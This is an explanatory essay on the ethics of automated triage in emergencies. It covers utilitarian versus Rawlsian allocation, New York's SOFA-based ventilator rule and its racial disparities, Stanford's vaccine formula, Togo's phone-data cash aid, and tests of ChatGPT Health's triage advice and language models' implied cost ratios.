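# Machines making ethical decisions in emergencies: what happens when human choices are copied at scale, and who is responsible

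## What does it mean for a machine to make an ethical decision in an emergency?

Triage is sorting people by priority when help cannot reach all of them at once. Nurses, ambulance dispatchers and army medics do it, and software now does some of it alongside them. It scores patients, ranks calls, or advises people at home on whether to go to hospital.

A simple case shows most of the difficulty. A building has collapsed, two people lie under the rubble, and the only rescue team can reach just one of them in time. Anna is badly hurt, and her chance of surviving is 20% without the team's help and 30% with it. Ben is less badly hurt, and his chance is 60% without help and 90% with it. Which of them should the team rescue?

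Those four percentages are predictions. They may be wrong, and someone could in principle check them against what happened to similar casualties. Deciding where to send the team also takes a value judgement about who should come first. Someone who wants the largest expected number of survivors would choose Ben, because going to him adds 30 percentage points to his chance of survival, while going to Anna adds 10 to hers. Someone who thinks the person in the worst position should come first would choose Anna, because that raises the lower of the two chances from 20% to 30%. They could agree on every percentage and still choose differently, so a better scanner or a larger dataset would not resolve their disagreement.

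Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, work through a case of the same form with one ventilator and two patients. They call the first criterion utilitarian and the second Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls. Health systems use both. Hospitals tend to treat the sickest first in normal times, but crisis standards of care (rules for rationing treatment when demand exceeds supply) favour those most likely to survive.

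Echenique and colleagues show that a rule for making that switch can undermine itself, leaving the planner with no choice that meets the rule's conditions. One such rule would be to act as a utilitarian when welfare falls below some threshold, such as 40% in the rubble case, and as a Rawlsian otherwise. If the planner declares a crisis and sends the team to Ben, the average chance of survival is 55%, which is too high for a crisis. If she declares normal times, she sends the team to Anna and measures welfare as a Rawlsian would, by the worst-off person's chance. That chance is 30%, which is low enough to be a crisis.

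Their repair is to let the weight on the worst-off person rise smoothly with welfare, and to require that the welfare level which sets the weight is also the level that results. In the simplest version, with $m$ for the average chance and $w$ for the lowest, welfare $v$ must satisfy

$$v = (1-v)\,m + v\,w, \quad\text{so}\quad v = \frac{m}{1+m-w}.$$

Sending the team to Ben then scores about 0.41 and sending it to Anna about 0.39, so the rule narrowly favours Ben. In the paper's larger model, with many patients, priority shifts to the most vulnerable once there are enough ventilators relative to the number of vulnerable people. The rule's consistency doesn't make it right, because how fast the weight should rise is another value judgement. The same paper also works out the opposite pattern, in which the worst-off gain priority as conditions get worse.

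Allocation software also combines predictions with value judgments. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) simulates an emergency with 500 patients, 50 imaging slots and 30 monitored beds. It keeps the predictive model fixed to isolate the effect of the rule that allocates the beds. The model ranks a patient who will deteriorate above one who won't about 85% of the time. The simulation calculates the benefit of giving a patient a bed by multiplying the estimated fall in that patient's risk, which is a prediction, by a severity weight, which reflects somebody's view of how much each kind of harm matters. The patients are synthetic, so the simulation illustrates the concept but is not evidence of how any real hospital performs.

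Calculations of this kind rest on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, gives the example of a choice between £100 for certain and a 50% chance of £300. The gamble has an expected value of £150, so a risk-neutral agent, who looks only at expected value, takes it. Plenty of people are risk-averse and would take the £100, because they don't want to risk ending up with nothing.

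Someone may prefer a smaller certain sum of money to a larger uncertain one simply because the first £100 is worth more to them than the next £200. This explanation doesn't apply to lives if each life counts the same. Yet Thoma argues that a human rescue coordinator who prefers a smaller certain rescue to a larger uncertain one is not necessarily irrational or immoral. The standard approach to designing artificial agents excludes such caution, because designers specify an objective and then program or train the system to maximise its expected value. Expected value also doesn't reflect how risk is distributed among people. If harm to one of two people is unavoidable and equally bad either way, harming a particular person for certain has the same expected value as tossing a fair coin to decide, though many would find the coin fairer. Designers therefore build an attitude to risk into the machine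 along with a ranking of claims, but they seldom discuss that attitude.

### What is special about emergencies

A bank that turns down a loan is mixing prediction and value as well. Emergencies differ in how many difficulties arrive together.

Scarcity is the most obvious constraint on decisions in an emergency, followed closely by lack of time. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026) looks at the Welsh service that decides where to send specialist critical care teams. Two people at a single hub monitor all emergency medical calls in Wales. People in such jobs are under pressure from the number of cases, their complexity and the speed of switching between them.

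The information is also unreliable, and more so for some people than for others. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a review of the ethics of drone swarms in disaster response, cites a test in which drones estimated heart rates from the air. The estimates were off by 14.3 beats per minute overall, and a third of the recordings failed. Motion, blood, dirt and skin tone all affected performance. Casualties whom the sensors read poorly may therefore get a lower priority for reasons unrelated to their injuries.

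Emergency decisions are also harder to appeal. An applicant who is refused a loan can complain or try another bank, but a casualty whom the team has driven past usually can't do anything about it. Longo argues that the people a system sorts, and not only its operators, need ways to challenge it. That seems right, but when a rescue lasts only minutes, a challenge would mainly help later casualties.

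Finally, competent people disagree. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, built its In the Moment programme around this fact. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) describes a decision as difficult when trusted decision-makers disagree, no right answer exists, and uncertainty, time pressure and conflicting values make it harder. The programme's manager, Matt Turek, noted that developers normally test an AI system against an answer key, which can't be written for these decisions because people don't agree on the answers. A later DARPA notice to prospective contractors (2025) separates such decisions from tasks that have a clear right or wrong answer.

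DARPA's definition combines disagreement among experienced medics with the absence of a right answer. We can observe that medics disagree about Anna and Ben, but this doesn't establish the much stronger claim that no right answer exists, since one side could be mistaken. Even if there is a right answer, the disagreement alone makes it hard to build or test a machine for such decisions.

### How a human choice gets into the machine

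The oldest way for a machine to make an ethical decision is to follow a rule that someone wrote in advance. Hospitals use one such rule, the Emergency Severity Index, to sort arriving patients into five levels. In its initial decision table, as *Fairness in Healthcare Processes* (2026) describes it, a patient who needs a life-saving intervention goes to level 1. A patient who doesn't, but who is at high risk, confused or in severe pain, goes to level 2. Everyone else goes to level 3 if they are likely to need many resources, level 4 if they are likely to need one, and level 5 if they are likely to need none.

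That table doesn't account for how likely the patient is to survive. START, a method that a hospital and a fire department in California developed in 1983 for mass-casualty incidents, treats extreme need differently. A casualty who still isn't breathing after a responder has repositioned the airway gets a black tag, for dead or expected to die, and the responder moves on. A programmer who codes either method is coding its creators' answer to the question about Anna and Ben. The same is true of newer protocols. The Aerial Remote Triage System, a drone-based method that Longo discusses, has a separate violet category because its designers thought it wrong to classify someone as dead from a distance. They made that moral decision before any supervisor looked at a screen.

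A second route is imitation, in which designers collect people's choices and fit the machine to them instead of writing down a principle. Thoma describes the crowd-sourced form, in which researchers gather typical responses to dilemmas and use them to guide the design. For example, they could ask ten thousand people where to send the team in the rubble case and program the majority answer. DARPA's programme uses trusted experts as its model instead of the crowd. Imitation is attractive when nobody can state the principle behind the choices. But without a stated principle, the machine may pick up habits that the same people would not defend if someone pointed them out.

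The third route is a default that results from training without anyone deliberately choosing it. Suppose a developer releases a general-purpose language model, and people ask it whether their chest pain needs an ambulance. No one has specified how the model should weigh a missed emergency against an unnecessary referral, but its answers still imply a weighting. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) treats this trade-off as the central value judgement in triage and expresses it as a cost ratio, meaning how many times worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral. Comparing the model's own probability estimates with its recommendations reveals the ratio. If the model starts recommending emergency care once it estimates a 10% chance that the patient needs it, it is behaving as though a missed emergency were nine times as bad as an unnecessary referral. A threshold of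 50% would mean it was treating the two errors as equally bad.

The routes mix in practice, and a written protocol may well use risk scores that a model learned from past patients. The distinction still matters because the routes differ in whom a decision can be traced to. A rule has authors who can defend it, and an imitated choice comes from people whose selection can be questioned. A default has neither group behind it, but a developer can measure it, instruct the model to use a different ratio, and then test whether the model complies.

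Automated vehicles raised these questions earlier. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) pointed out that a human driver chooses how to crash in the moment, whereas an automated car follows logic that someone coded "months or years ago". He also warned that a car that learned from drivers might copy their instinct for self-preservation. In a companion chapter, *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2014) argued that ethical choices arise well before any crash, because even giving a cyclist extra room moves risk from one person to another.

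### Acting and advising

Some systems make decisions that take effect unless a person intervenes, while others give advice that a person must accept before anything happens. DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) anticipates both fully automated decisions and semi-automated ones that a human can override. The research on Welsh dispatch is about assisting the people at the hub. Longo cites triage experiments that suggest advice and task delegation keep people more engaged, and preserve ethical compliance better, than autonomous triage does.

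The line between advising and deciding is not always clear, though. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* describes triage as a preparatory decision, one that people make to ease or speed up a later, more substantive one. Software that only orders the queue of calls is formally giving advice. But if the dispatcher has time for only the first twenty calls, the software has in effect decided which calls get handled.

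A machine "decides", in this sense, when its output settles or helps to settle what happens to somebody. It can do so without understanding the stakes or being able to deserve blame. Thoma treats present artificial agents as proxies that make decisions on behalf of human beings, because they process information and choose without continuous human input but lack the agency that would make them morally responsible. It is often unclear which people a machine is deciding for. It might be deciding for the local rescue service that would otherwise have made the call, or for the designer or regulator who controls every copy of the system at once.

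### What scale adds

When a human coordinator chooses to send a team to Anna rather than Ben, the choice directs only one team, and a colleague in the next county might choose Ben. If both control rooms run the same software, the choice will be the same in both, and in every other room that runs it. Thoma observes that human coordinators usually face such a dramatic choice at most once in their lives, whereas a designer settles many cases at once, has time to reflect, and has to be explicit. Reflecting beforehand is surely better than improvising. But the disagreement among competent people, which used to show up as variation from place to place, disappears from the results without anyone having resolved it. Someone in Anna's position used to have a chance that depended on who was on shift, but with shared software, either everyone in that position gets the team or no one does.

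Machines are also fast, which is usually why people buy them. Longo notes that crisis technologies are often explicitly meant to act faster than unaided humans could. That speed also means an oversight can affect many cases before anyone notices a pattern.

The choice can also outlive the circumstances that made it sensible. Turek raised a similar objection to fixed risk values in DARPA's announcement of the programme. He thought they might work for self-driving cars, where traffic signs and the rules of the road don't change, but not for combat, where conditions shift quickly and the commander's intent changes from one scenario to the next. Organisations can also make early choices harder to change. Longo describes how early decisions about what an interface displays become part of operating procedures and training, and then shape who is responsible for what for years afterwards. In the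 rubble case, a rule that sends the team to Ben because there is only one team will still leave Anna until last after nine more teams have arrived, unless somebody made the number of teams an input.

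## What happened when scarce care and aid were allocated by formula in the COVID-19 pandemic?

When COVID-19 reached New York in March 2020, the state already had a written rule for deciding who would get a ventilator if hospitals ran short. The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law, a state advisory body, had set out the rule in its *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015), written for an influenza pandemic. Other states had followed an earlier version from 2007.

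Like most crisis standards of care in the United States, New York's rule relies on the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment). Clinicians give a patient 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems, using measurements such as blood oxygen, blood pressure and creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. The total ranges from 0 to 24, with higher scores for sicker patients. Researchers first developed the score for intensive care patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection (Tolchin, Oladele and colleagues, 2021, *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*). Rationing rules treat a high score as a prediction that the patient will probably die even with treatment. They use cut-offs to divide patients into priority groups, and in a severe shortage only the group with the lowest scores gets the scarce treatment.

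### How New York's rule works

The rule is meant to save the most lives, and a life counts as saved if the patient survives the current illness, regardless of how many more years they might live. The Task Force refused to favour health workers or to give older patients lower priority because of their age. It also assigned the decision to a triage officer or committee that never meets the patient. The patient's own doctor only supplies the clinical data.

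The triage officer begins by excluding patients whose condition would kill them almost immediately even with aggressive treatment. Examples are an unwitnessed cardiac arrest and a brain injury so severe that the patient doesn't move in response to pain. These patients receive palliative care and any other treatment that might help.

Next, the officer gives everyone else a colour. *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* (Han and Koch, 2020) sets out the cut-offs. Patients with a score below 7 are red and have the highest priority. Those with scores from 8 to 11 are yellow and get a ventilator if any remain after the red group. Patients with higher scores are blue, as are the excluded patients, and people who don't need a ventilator are green. If there are too few ventilators for the red group, they are allocated by lottery, except that a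 child goes ahead of an adult with the same chance of survival.

The Task Force described red patients as those likely to recover with a ventilator and unlikely to recover without one. The reasoning for rescuing Ben from the rubble similarly compared his chances with and without help. But a SOFA score only measures how sick someone is, so it can't distinguish a patient whom a ventilator would save from an equally sick patient whom it wouldn't.

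A patient who gets a ventilator can later lose it. The officer reassesses each patient after 48 hours, again after 120 hours, and then every 48 hours. To stay red at 48 hours, a patient needs a score below 11 and a clear improvement. At 120 hours, the score must be below 7, with further improvement. If a new red patient is waiting, the officer can withdraw a ventilator from someone who has fallen into the blue group, or from someone in the yellow group if no blue patients are on ventilators. A lottery chooses among patients of the same colour. Nobody in the red group loses a ventilator, even if another red patient is waiting.

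Families can appeal before a decision takes effect, but only on procedural grounds, for example if the officer overlooked one of the criteria. A periodic review of all cases would check whether staff followed the rule. The Task Force wanted hospitals across the state to use the same protocol, but kept it voluntary because it was "untested in actual circumstances" and clinicians might need to adapt it.

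When Wunsch, Hill and colleagues (2020) tried to turn the text into code for *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators*, they found that the published cut-offs gave no colour to a patient with a score of exactly 7. They put these patients in the top group. A committee could settle such a case with common sense, but a program needs an instruction, and whoever writes it decides the priority of everyone with that score.

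Hospitals almost never used the rule. Han and Koch, who worked on the guideline as Task Force staff, wrote in July 2020 that no state or hospital had officially used SOFA scores to allocate ventilators during the pandemic. *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports one case of ventilator rationing in the city that followed the guideline. Tolchin and colleagues report that hospitals in Connecticut's Yale New Haven system approved a rationing protocol but never activated it. Nearly everything researchers know about how these rules perform therefore comes from applying them to old patient records.

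### What the rule would have done in spring 2020

Walsh and colleagues simulated rationing using the records of a New York City hospital system that had 263 ventilators before the pandemic. In the simulation, rationing began once 95% of these were in use, which happened on 31 March 2020. The simulated crisis lasted 15 days and involved 674 patients. The hospitals actually found enough ventilators, so the researchers knew which patients had survived with one. They assumed that anyone who lost or was refused a ventilator would die, and ran the simulation 10,000 times because the rule uses lotteries.

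In the simulation, a rule meant to save the most lives moved ventilators to patients who were less likely to survive than those who went without. On average, about 164 patients (24.3%) lost a ventilator or never got one, and 44.4% of them had survived in real life. Among the newly intubated patients who received a reallocated ventilator, 34.8% had survived.

The difference in survival has a P value of .06, which narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. If the two groups had the same chance of survival, a gap at least this large would turn up about 6% of the time. The data also come from one hospital system in one exceptionally bad month. Although the Task Force's summary describes taking a ventilator away to give it to a red patient, only 57% of the simulated recipients were red. The rest were yellow or blue, which lowered the recipients' survival rate. But patients who were red on the day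 of intubation survived only 40.2% of the time, so restricting reallocation to them might have closed the gap without producing a benefit.

In an average run of the simulation, staff withdrew 154 ventilators from patients, about 71 of whom would otherwise have lived, and gave them to patients of whom about 53 lived. This is modest evidence that the rule would have increased deaths. It is better evidence that the rule would not have saved more lives, and withdrawing ventilators is hard to justify without a clear gain.

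Withdrawal of ventilators accounted for about 95% of the rationing. Nearly half of the patients affected had already spent at least seven days on a ventilator, and had either a score between 8 and 11 or a lower score that had stopped improving. In reality, 60.6% of them survived. The likely reason, which Han and Koch had pointed out in 2020, is that studies of COVID-19 patients put the median time on a ventilator at 10 to 14 days, so patients could be on course to recover and still fail a test of improvement after five. They advised against following the timetable strictly for COVID-19. The Task Force had expected changes of this kind and had called for data collection during a pandemic, but a hospital that programmed the 2015 text unchanged would have applied the influenza timetable to COVID-19 patients.

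Walsh and colleagues put more weight on the lottery within the blue group. On a typical day, between a quarter and a third of ventilated patients were in the blue group, and the rule selected among them at random, as though their chances were equal. On the worst day, the rule took ventilators from 29 people.

The simulation also followed the common practice of counting any missing organ measurement as normal, which gave some patients top priority only because nobody had recorded how sick they were. Nearly a third of the patients in the red group on the day of intubation were missing at least three of the six measurements. Only 20% of those patients survived, about the same as in the blue group. Such gaps are hard to avoid in a surge. For example, doctors had given many patients paralysing drugs, which make it difficult to assess the nervous system.

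The researchers then tried a revised rule that divided the blue group into three according to the latest SOFA score, so that the sickest would lose their ventilators first. Of the patients who lost a ventilator or went without one under this rule, only 25.3% would have survived, compared with 44.4% under the original, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But the revised rule affected about 24 more people, because the original had left some ventilators with patients who were about to die, and their deaths freed the machines without anyone having to withdraw them.

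Multiplying out the averages gives about 47 people who would have lived but lose their ventilators under the revised rule, down from 73. That is a large improvement, though Walsh and colleagues tested the revision on the same patients whose records had exposed the problem. The revised rule also leaves less to chance. The same 81 people lost out in every run, while the original lottery would have spared some of them some of the time. Someone who thinks every patient should have some chance will see this as a loss, even if more people survive.

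Patients' prospects also depend on which rule their hospital has picked. Wunsch and colleagues compared New York's guideline with an early version of another prominent one, by the physicians Douglas White and Bernard Lo, which adds points for chronic illnesses to account for longer-term survival. They applied both to 40,439 intensive care admissions of ventilated patients from 2014 and 2015. New York's rule put 3,612 admissions in the lowest-priority group and White and Lo's put 1,738 there, but only 655 admissions were in that group under both rules. Another 1,434 had the lowest priority under New York's rule and the highest under White and Lo's.

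Some of that disagreement is deliberate, since the rules have different goals. But many patients in the lowest groups survived: 39% under New York's rule and 56% under White and Lo's. Using each patient's worst readings from the first 24 hours instead of the first readings changed 60% of the scores. Two hospitals with the same rule could therefore rank the same patient differently if they programmed the score to use different readings.

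### Race and the SOFA score

A formula that does not include race can still treat racial groups differently if the same measurement reflects different levels of health in different groups. For example, Black patients have higher average creatinine than white patients with the same kidney function, and higher creatinine adds points to the SOFA score.

The largest of these studies, *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021), examined 111,885 intensive care encounters with Black and white patients at 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. It sorted them using the SOFA cut-offs from three rationing systems, developed in Pennsylvania, New York and Maryland. In the top priority group of every system, Black patients died less often than white patients. Under New York's cut-offs, the death rates in this group were 4.0%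 for Black patients and 5.1% for white patients.

If Black patients survive more often than white patients with the same score, the score overstates their risk of death and can put them at a disadvantage. Some Black patients just outside the top priority group would then be as likely to survive as white patients just inside it. Miller and colleagues estimated how many by raising the cut-offs for Black patients until those who qualified had the same mortality as white patients who qualified, which took two extra points. In a severe shortage, the existing cut-offs would have wrongly denied top priority in 9.0% of encounters with Black patients under New York's system and 15.6% under Pennsylvania's.

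Those estimates depend on averages across a whole group, which may not reflect the patients close to a cut-off. Before any adjustment, the survival advantage of Black patients was statistically clear only at scores of 0 to 3 and at 5. New York's cut-offs already put all of those patients in the top priority group, so their better survival doesn't show that the rule demoted anyone. Results for the lowest priority group matter more, because its members would lose out first. After Miller and colleagues adjusted for differences between hospitals, Black patients in New York's lowest group had odds of death about 21% lower than white patients in the same group. So there is good evidence that the score is less accurate for Black patients, but it is much less certain how many it would have harmed.

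Walsh and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign that New York's rule would have made racial disparities worse. In their simulation, Black patients made up 11.6% of those who lost or never got a ventilator and 12.2% of those who received a reallocated one. The study had little power to detect a worsening, because it included only 82 Black patients and nearly a third of all patients had no known race recorded. It also mostly examined decisions to withdraw ventilators from people who had been on them for days, while Miller and colleagues looked at scores around the time of admission.

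But the two findings could both be true even with perfect data, because they concern different questions. Suppose a rule refuses ventilators to 20 out of 100 Black patients and 20 out of 100 white patients. If five of the Black patients refused had better prospects than people who got ventilators, and none of the white patients refused did, the rule has still treated Black patients worse. Counting who lands in each group won't reveal this, and Miller and colleagues criticise an earlier study for doing only that. Wunsch and colleagues found a similarly even split in the same database that Miller and colleagues used. Black patients made up 12.4% of the lowest group under New York's rule and 12.8% of the highest.

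*The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* (Roy, Showstark and colleagues, 2021) found that, among 2,554 COVID-19 patients in the Yale records, 19% of Black patients had a score of 6 or more within a day of admission, compared with 13% of white patients. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and several other factors, Black patients were not significantly more likely to die. Tolchin and colleagues calculated that Black patients had 49% higher odds of a score of 6 or more, but they studied the same hospitals over nearly the same months, so their result is not independent confirmation. Most patients in both studies never needed intensive care, so the figures don't show how many would have been refused it.

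The two complaints about the score call for different remedies. The first is that the score is inaccurate for Black patients. A better score could fix this, but removing creatinine might not be enough. Miller and colleagues found that Black patients were less likely to die than white patients with the same kidney points, but more likely to die than white patients with the same points for blood clotting. The second complaint is that Black patients may really be sicker when they reach hospital, because of worse housing, riskier jobs and poorer access to care. Even a perfectly accurate score would then give them lower priority because of those disadvantages. Miller and colleagues mention proposals to reserve some treatment for people from disadvantaged areas, or to take social disadvantage into account when ranking patients. These could reduce the number of patients expected to survive, and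 whether fairness justifies that is a value judgement.

### Stanford's vaccine formula

Allocating vaccines in December 2020 was simpler, because nobody had to take a dose away from anyone. Stanford's medical centre in California used a formula to choose which staff would get its first 5,000 doses. Chen (2020), in *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents*, reported for ProPublica that the list included seven of the centre's more than 1,300 residents. Residents are qualified doctors in specialist training, and many of them were treating COVID-19 patients in person.

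*This Is the Stanford Vaccine Algorithm That Left Out Frontline Doctors* (Guo and Hao, 2020, MIT Technology Review) describes the formula, which added up points for age, for the employee's job and for categories in California's public health guidance. It used no machine learning. Points rose steadily with age, and anyone over 65 or under 25 got a bonus. Most residents are in their late twenties or thirties, so they got few age points and no bonus. Job points depended largely on how common COVID-19 had been among staff in the same role and department. Residents rotate between departments and had no fixed one on file, so they missed out on points for the places where they worked.

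Each input was reasonable. Older people are more likely to die of COVID-19, and past infections among staff are some guide to future ones. But the formula did not directly measure contact with infected patients, the main reason for vaccinating hospital staff early. It counted an infection caught at home the same as one caught on a ward.

In the New York simulation, a missing measurement made patients look healthier and moved them up the list, while at Stanford a missing department moved people down. Whoever builds a formula has to decide how to treat missing data, and this seemingly technical choice can help or hurt a whole group of people if the missing data are all theirs.

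The residents protested, and Stanford apologised and promised to revise the plan. The residents could protest because they worked in the same buildings, knew one another and could see who was on the list. Vaccination also continued for months, so there was time to correct the mistake. A patient who had lost a ventilator would have had neither this contact with others affected nor time for a correction.

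### Cash aid in Togo

In 2020, Togo's government wanted to send emergency cash to its poorest citizens, but it had no up-to-date register of who they were, and a door-to-door survey during a pandemic would have been slow and risky. Researchers often worry about using AI for such a task. *Ethical implications related to processing of personal data and artificial intelligence*, a review of research on humanitarian crises, found that 48 of the 66 studies discussing AI raised the possibility that biased data processing would lead to an unfair distribution of aid.

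The government already had a cash programme called Novissi, which paid people through their mobile phones. It worked with researchers and the charity GiveDirectly to extend the programme to rural areas. They first used satellite images and other data to find the poorest districts. Then they surveyed several thousand people by phone about their living standards, and trained a model to recognise the patterns of phone use that went with poverty. The model estimated how poor other subscribers were from their phone records, and the programme paid those the model ranked as poorest.

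*Machine Learning and Phone Data Can Improve Targeting of Humanitarian Aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) measured this method's exclusion errors, meaning how often it missed people it should have reached. The phone method made 4 to 21% fewer exclusion errors than the geographic options the government was considering, such as paying everyone in the poorest areas. It made 9 to 35% more exclusion errors than methods that need a complete social register.

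The relevance of those comparisons depends on what the government could have done instead. Togo had no such register, so in 2020 the choice was between the phone method and a cruder one. The phone method was better, though only slightly at the lower end of the range. A country that has a good register, or time to build one, would have reason to prefer it. The programme's success in the emergency is therefore a weak argument for using phone data permanently.

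The model could not rank anyone without a phone because it had no records for them, and the poorest people are the least likely to own one. The designers also made a value judgement when they trained the model to find poverty. Someone who had been comfortable in January 2020 and lost their whole income in April might well have ranked below a person who had been poor all along. That priority is defensible, but a programme to replace lost earnings would have needed a different target.

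Errors in cash aid were also easier to correct than errors in hospitals. A family wrongly left out could still receive money later, though it might have gone hungry in the meantime. A fairly inaccurate model is therefore more acceptable for distributing cash than for withdrawing ventilators.

### Ethics with urgency

Early in the pandemic, Tzachor, Whittlestone and colleagues argued in *Artificial intelligence in a crisis needs ethics with urgency* that AI could help save lives, but that the speed of its introduction called for new approaches to ethics. A summary from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, *AI in a crisis needs ethics with urgency* (2020), lists three minimum requirements: developers should quickly try to anticipate risks, there should be ways to ensure systems behave as intended, and independent ethical oversight should continue after a system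 is in use. The summary adds that meeting them could bring benefits sooner, because people would trust the technology more.

New York had done far more to anticipate risks than any team could do during a crisis. The Task Force spent years on its guideline, consulted clinicians, lawyers and ethicists, held 13 focus groups around the state, and planned for continuing review. Yet nobody had shown that the rule would pick out the patients most likely to survive. Wunsch and colleagues ran their comparison in spring 2020 on records that were already five years old, so a similar test would have been possible before the pandemic. It could have revealed the missing category for a score of 7 and the high survival rate in the lowest group. Monitoring during the emergency would still have been necessary, because no earlier test could have shown how long COVID-19 patients would need ventilators.

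At Yale, software calculated every patient's SOFA score every four hours. Roy and colleagues report that five physicians checked it by working out the scores of 50 patients by hand, and the typical difference between their scores and the software's was zero. The check showed that the software added up the points correctly, but it couldn't show whether the points predicted survival equally well for Black and white patients.

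Stanford's mistake would have been much easier to catch. Before sending invitations, someone could have counted how many people in each job were on the list and asked whether seven residents seemed right. This check would have taken minutes and required no ethical theory, but someone would have needed the authority to stop the rollout, which "oversight" doesn't necessarily include. The episode lends some support to CSER's claim about speed, since Stanford had to rework its plan in public after losing the confidence of its own doctors.

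Togo comes closest to meeting the second requirement. The team checked the model's rankings against survey data and compared its errors with those of other methods. They could do this because surveys can measure poverty, at least roughly, and because the designers had said whom they wanted to reach. "Behaving as intended" is harder to test when the intention is vague. The designers of a ventilator rule might say only that it should be fair to Black patients. Using the same hospital records, one reviewer could then pass New York's cut-offs after comparing Black patients' share of each priority group, while another could fail them after comparing death rates within the groups.

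## What value judgements do language models make when nobody has stated any?

New York's Task Force wrote down how it wanted to rank patients, so anyone could read the ranking and object to it. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to go to hospital has no such document to read. The answer still depends on a default trade-off, which is how a system weighs harms when nobody has told it how to weigh them.

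### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) began testing it two days later and report the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests. They then produced 960 cases by varying the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance.

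ChatGPT Health had to assign each patient to one of four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had already judged which level was right. For half of the scenario versions, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

In 64 of the cases, the only correct advice was to go to the emergency department. ChatGPT Health instead advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of them (52%). But all 64 cases were variants of just two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In its explanations, the tool described slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that the asthma patient wasn't breathing well enough, but discounted it, partly because he could still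 speak in full sentences.

The tool missed none of the 128 cases in a separate set of textbook emergencies, such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, makes the same distinction in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), saying the problem lay in more complicated cases, where the tool misjudged how long a patient could wait. The 52% failure rate therefore applies to two conditions, and mostly to one of them.

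The cases with two acceptable answers tell us more about the default trade-off, because neither answer counts as a medical mistake. When the physicians accepted either the emergency department or a doctor within 48 hours, ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent option 73% of the time. In the mildest cases it leaned towards more care, sending 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to a doctor, though never to an emergency department. Someone who thought that emergency beds were scarce and doctors' appointments plentiful might deliberately make both choices, but a habit of picking the middle of the scale would produce the same pattern.

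Some of ChatGPT Health's behaviour is hard to interpret as a value judgement. In one case, a patient had suicidal thoughts and had considered a method. The tool showed a crisis-line banner in all 16 variants without test results, but in none of the 16 that included normal blood tests. Normal blood tests don't make a suicidal patient safer, so this difference is hard to defend as a weighing of harms.

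OpenAI told Pulse Today, a British news site for health professionals, that it welcomed independent research but that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the tool. According to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, the company also said it had designed the tool for continuing conversations, in which users can add context, rather than for a single question and answer.

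### From a threshold to a cost ratio

A system can miss an emergency because it doesn't recognise the signs. It can also recognise a real chance of an emergency and still not recommend hospital, because the chance is below its threshold for referral. More medical knowledge would help with the first problem but not necessarily the second.

The cost ratio makes the second problem precise. Suppose that an unnecessary referral has a cost of 1 and a missed emergency has a cost of $C$, and let $p$ be the probability that the patient needs emergency care. Referring the patient has an expected cost of $1-p$, because the referral is unnecessary with that probability. Not referring has an expected cost of $pC$. Someone who wants the lowest expected cost should therefore refer when

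$$pC > 1-p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{1}{1+C}.$$

If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the threshold for sending a patient to hospital is about a 9% chance of an emergency. The threshold is 17% if a missed emergency is five times as bad, and 50% if the two errors are equally bad. If an unnecessary referral is ten times as bad as a missed emergency, the threshold is 91%. A patient with a 30% chance of an emergency should go to hospital in the first two cases but not in the other two.

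Rearranging the formula shows that a system that starts referring patients at a probability of $t$ has a cost ratio of $(1-t)/t$.

### How much of the failure was a value judgement?

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* applies this reasoning to the ChatGPT Health cases. The researchers asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs or decisions. In a separate conversation, they asked whether the patient should go to the emergency department now, yes or no. They then estimated the probability at which the model switched from no to yes, and converted it into a cost ratio. They tested six models, each at three levels of reasoning, using 1,248 cases.

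A single ratio described most models fairly well. A rule that referred everyone above the estimated threshold generally matched 80 to 100% of a model's decisions. The default ratios all favoured safety, some moderately and others strongly, and they changed with how much the model reasoned before answering. A hospital that switched to a new model, or turned down the reasoning to save money, could change its triage policy without knowing it.

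The researchers couldn't run this procedure on ChatGPT Health itself because the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available and OpenAI hasn't published its configuration. Instead, they compared ChatGPT Health's published decisions with probability estimates from GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly powered it. Their main analysis used 576 cases, including 64 clear emergencies. ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. The other models in the comparison caught 94 to 100%, with false-alarm rates of 12 to 28%.

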